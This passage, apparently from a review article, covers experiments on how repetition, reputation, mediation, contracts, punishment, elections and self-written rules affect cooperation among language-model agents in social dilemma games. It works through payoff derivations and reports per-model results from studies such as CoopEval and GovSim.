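- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

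Under mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players then voted on which proposal to use. Players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

### Why selfish players could cooperate

Each mechanism gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate, which the Prisoner's Dilemma shows most simply. Suppose that under repetition, both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. If δ is the chance of another round, a player that keeps cooperating expects

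2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

while one that defects now expects

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At the 80% used in the experiment, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. Even if the retaliation lasted only three rounds, the defector would gain 1 point but lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points on average.

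A contract can work in a single round. The table shows what a player earns if the players agree that a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Defect** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does.

A mediator can achieve nearly the same result without transferring any points. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 points by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner defects on its own, the player gets 1 either way, so a player never loses by delegating.

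Reputation needs more than a record of each agent's own actions to work well. If agent A defected against agent B, A may be a cheat, or it may have been punishing B for cheating someone else. A player that sees only A's record cannot tell which, and may punish A for enforcing the rule. The fuller version of the mechanism gives players the information they need to distinguish the two cases.

Tewolde and colleagues combine these arguments, most of them known from earlier game theory, in one theorem. It applies to any game with an equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other outcome. Mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can each make that better outcome an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation require that another round be likely enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that every player would still want to carry out its plan,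 including its threats, even after someone broke the agreement.

The theorem proves that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms. A player only loses by cooperating with a partner who will defect in every round, and gains nothing by signing a contract if the partner refuses every contract. Whether a group cooperates therefore depends on what its members expect of one another, and the experiment tests whether language models settle on the cooperative equilibrium.

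### Results before and after selection

The researchers scaled all payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The table's single-game columns show average payoffs on this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
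| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With one, the models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. The mechanisms therefore seem to have changed which choice selfish reasoning leads to, as they are meant to in theory.

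Repetition was much less effective in the public goods game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that stops cooperating to punish one free rider also hurts the rest of the group, as it does among reinforcement learners. A contract avoids this because it can penalize only the free rider.

The last column shows what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. The researchers started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, let each model's share grow faster the more it earned against the current mix.

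In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this process can only reduce cooperation. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, which is always 1 point more.

Repetition changes the comparison. Take an invented population of agents that retaliate forever and agents that always defect, with an 80% chance of another round. The average payoffs per round are:

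| | Against a retaliator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Retaliator** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Defector** | 1.4 | 1 |

If half the population retaliates, retaliators average 1.4 and defectors 1.2, so retaliators spread. As they do, defectors meet fewer agents they can profit from. But if retaliators make up less than a quarter of the population, they earn less than defectors and die out. Selection therefore raises cooperation only where enough agents already reward it, and the six models evidently met that condition.

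GPT-4o's results show the same reversal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without a mechanism, it earned 0.72 points while the others earned between 1.06 and 1.28, because it still cooperated about half the time. Under mediation it again earned the least, 1.31 against 1.75 or more, this time because it often failed to delegate. In some cases it worked out that delegating was the best choice and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Selection removes GPT-4o in both settings, so the population loses its most cooperative member when there is no mechanism and its least reliable one under mediation.

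High average welfare can also occur alongside large differences between models. Contracts move points between players, and some models signed unfavorable ones. Before selection, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged less than it would have earned if everyone had defected.

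Most groups needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as withholding, no matter what the other players did. Good mediators were less common in that game, and the two weakest models did not reliably use them. This explains why contracts led mediation before selection but not afterwards.

### Why reputation did so little

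Under the theorem, the fuller form of reputation is equivalent to repetition, but agents using it recovered less than a quarter of the possible gain, partly because many models defected at the start, before anyone had a record. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all but the Gemini models free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds, so nearly everyone they met later had a bad record.

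The models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, so an agent in such a population has little reason to build a good reputation. But they punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

Welfare was lower when models could also see the records of their partners' partners, although in theory that information is necessary to tell cheats from punishers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, whereas an incentive to protect one's reputation would have the opposite effect. Repetition was about equally effective when the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. This is consistent with the theory, since all three are well above the threshold of one half, but it doesn't show whether the models would behave differently below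 that threshold.

The results were very different in a Stag Hunt that the researchers ran as a check. Both forms of reputation brought models within about 0.1 points of the maximum of 5, while contracts brought them to only 4.3. Fear is the only motive to defect in this game, so the models could apparently use reputation to overcome fear but not greed.

People seem to handle reputation better, and they cleaned more in Clean Up when others could identify them. Tewolde and colleagues cite a human experiment in which participants gave more when third parties returned their help than when the person they had helped did. They add that the experiment tested a somewhat different situation, in which someone who has received help passes it on to a stranger.

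### Agents that could choose to be punished

People in public goods experiments often enforce contributions by paying to reduce another player's earnings, which none of these mechanisms allows. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models that option by adapting the experiment in which people moved into the group that allowed sanctions over 30 rounds.

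Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. Everyone had another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents could not talk, and their identity numbers changed every round. The prompts gave them no goal.

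If all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its owner. Contributing everything instead of nothing therefore costs an agent about 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing a free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens, more than it saved by not contributing. Rewards would have the same effect only if the six gave a full contributor at least 16 tokens between them.

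| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
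| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The four models without extended reasoning contributed most, and all their agents gave more than 5 tokens. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's agents free-rode 69% of the time, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. One agent wrote that in the group without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The low and medium versions of o3-mini mostly gave about half their tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and the high version of o3-mini were each run only once.

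Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the reverse, so it is doubtful that sanctions kept the agents contributing. Llama's agents had almost no free riders to punish, and GPT-4o-mini's contributed well even though they chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time. The experiment did not include a version of the game in which neither group had sanctions, so it cannot show how much the agents would have contributed anyway.

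The contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models has also not held up in newer models. In *CoopEval*, Qwen3-30B and the Gemini version without reasoning defected as consistently as the rest. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced. The instructions may also matter, since *CoopEval* told its models to maximise their own points.

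### Does punishment raise contributions?

Studies that compare the same model with and without punishment found less favourable results than the human experiments. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open models in the classic game, with four players, ten rounds and the option to pay 1 point to remove 3. In four of the nine models with enough data, the option to punish lowered final contributions, by up to 53% of what an agent could give. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

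One reason may be that most of these models kept contributing when nobody could punish, whereas human contributions usually decline. Only one of eleven models showed a decline, and seven ended the game giving more than at the start. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, likewise found flat or rising contributions in Qwen 2.5 models of every size. When agents already give nearly everything, punishment has little room to raise contributions and can easily disrupt them. Heavy punishment may also be both a cause and a result of falling contributions, since agents have more to punish once others start giving less.

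Where contributions do decline, punishment can help. In an example from one run of a five-round game in *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions fell from 46% of the maximum to zero without punishment. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% after the first round and stayed there, although the agents did not punish again. This is an example of success, so it does not show how often punishment works.

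These results also depend on details that should not matter. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which a Prisoner's Dilemma prompt listed the two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. An effect of punishment found with one model and one prompt is therefore weak evidence about language-model agents in general.

### Leaders and laws

A group can also choose a leader or write its own rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the GovSim fishery, where eight agents fished for up to six cycles. Four candidates, prompted to be anything from altruistic to competitive, proposed policies, and the other four voted. The winner saw everyone's true catch and reported on it, but could not force anyone to obey.

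Across three models, groups with elections caught 55% more fish in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. Voters usually preferred candidates who cared about the group. However, the groups without leaders had only neutral agents, while half the members of the groups with elections had been given a personality. Altruists caught very little themselves, so their presence could explain some of the improvement.

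The results for GPT-4o suggest that the leader's policy mattered more than whether the leader was elected. When the prompts encouraged honesty, groups with an elected leader caught 179 tons on average, while groups under a permanent leader who cared about everyone's catch caught 221 tons and shared it more equally. Groups under a permanent competitive leader caught 101 tons, about what they would get by emptying the lake at once. Elections were useful mainly as protection against a competitive leader.

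*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that a search program had found in advance by trying many versions. In a public goods game with six agents, the program's rules were to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who gave less. The agents' own rules set minimum contributions and sometimes a percentage penalty, but in 30 runs across three games the agents never proposed paying to punish one another. On a measure that combined productivity, survival and lack of conflict, the program's rules scored 0.47 and the agents' rules scored 0.38.

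The order reversed when the researchers changed the game so that each contributed token returned only 0.75 tokens to the whole group. Contributing now reduced the group's total, but the imported rules still required it and set penalties for refusing. Groups with imported rules scored 0.48, compared with 0.51 for groups with no rules and 0.54 for groups that wrote their own. Ostrom's principles that rules should suit local conditions and that users should be able to change them address the same problem.

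Rehm let agents write laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority approved. In a lake with enough fish for everyone, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons.

In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons per round, exactly enough for four agents but not for all five, who needed 35. Self-government barely helped, with 2.5% of groups avoiding starvation compared with none without it. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but across all versions of the lake, only 1.6% of proposals passed when the voters could see whom they would remove. In a controlled test, an expulsion law passed 8% of the time when it named someone at once and 55% when it would take effect later. A shared reserve of 100 tons raised the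 share of groups avoiding starvation to 27.5%, mostly without any expulsions.

In both studies, agents were reluctant to authorise serious penalties against members of their own group. In laboratory experiments, human groups that voted on punishment rules mostly came to allow punishing low contributors. But a fine is much easier to approve than an expulsion, and a voter in Rehm's lake might be the one expelled.

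In one version of Borah's experiments with a single powerful agent, a limit on that agent's harvest stopped it from taking everything the others had left. Borah compares the limit to a graduated sanction, but the software makes overharvesting impossible, so nobody has to detect it or decide on a penalty.

### Who upholds the agreement?

The same is true, less visibly, of the mechanisms in *CoopEval*. Its software keeps accurate records, carries out the mediator's plan and collects every payment, without taking any points from the players for doing so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, so it would still be worthwhile if enforcement took less than 1 point from each of them. But each would prefer that the other give up the points. The agents never face this problem, which villagers who hired forest guards had to solve before their rules could work.

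Repetition is the exception, because the players carry out the threat themselves and only need to remember what happened. Its score of 0.99 after selection is therefore in some ways more impressive than the perfect scores of mediation and contracts, although adding a third player hurt it more than any other mechanism.

The benchmark leaves out discussion, the method that worked best for people relative to its cost. Tewolde and colleagues exclude it because an unenforced promise does not change the payoffs, so defecting remains the better choice. By that reasoning, discussion should have done nothing in Ostrom's laboratory games, but it secured most of the possible gain there. It also helped language models in GovSim. Ranking mechanisms by what they offer purely selfish players can therefore miss one that helps both people and language models.

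All four games are also small payoff tables. The players know every possible outcome in advance, and the software can identify exactly who defected. In a harvesting world, an agent defects through hundreds of small actions whose harm appears later, and a contract has to specify which of them count as defection. In Harvest, researchers worked out in advance which acts the reinforcement learners' contracts would penalize.
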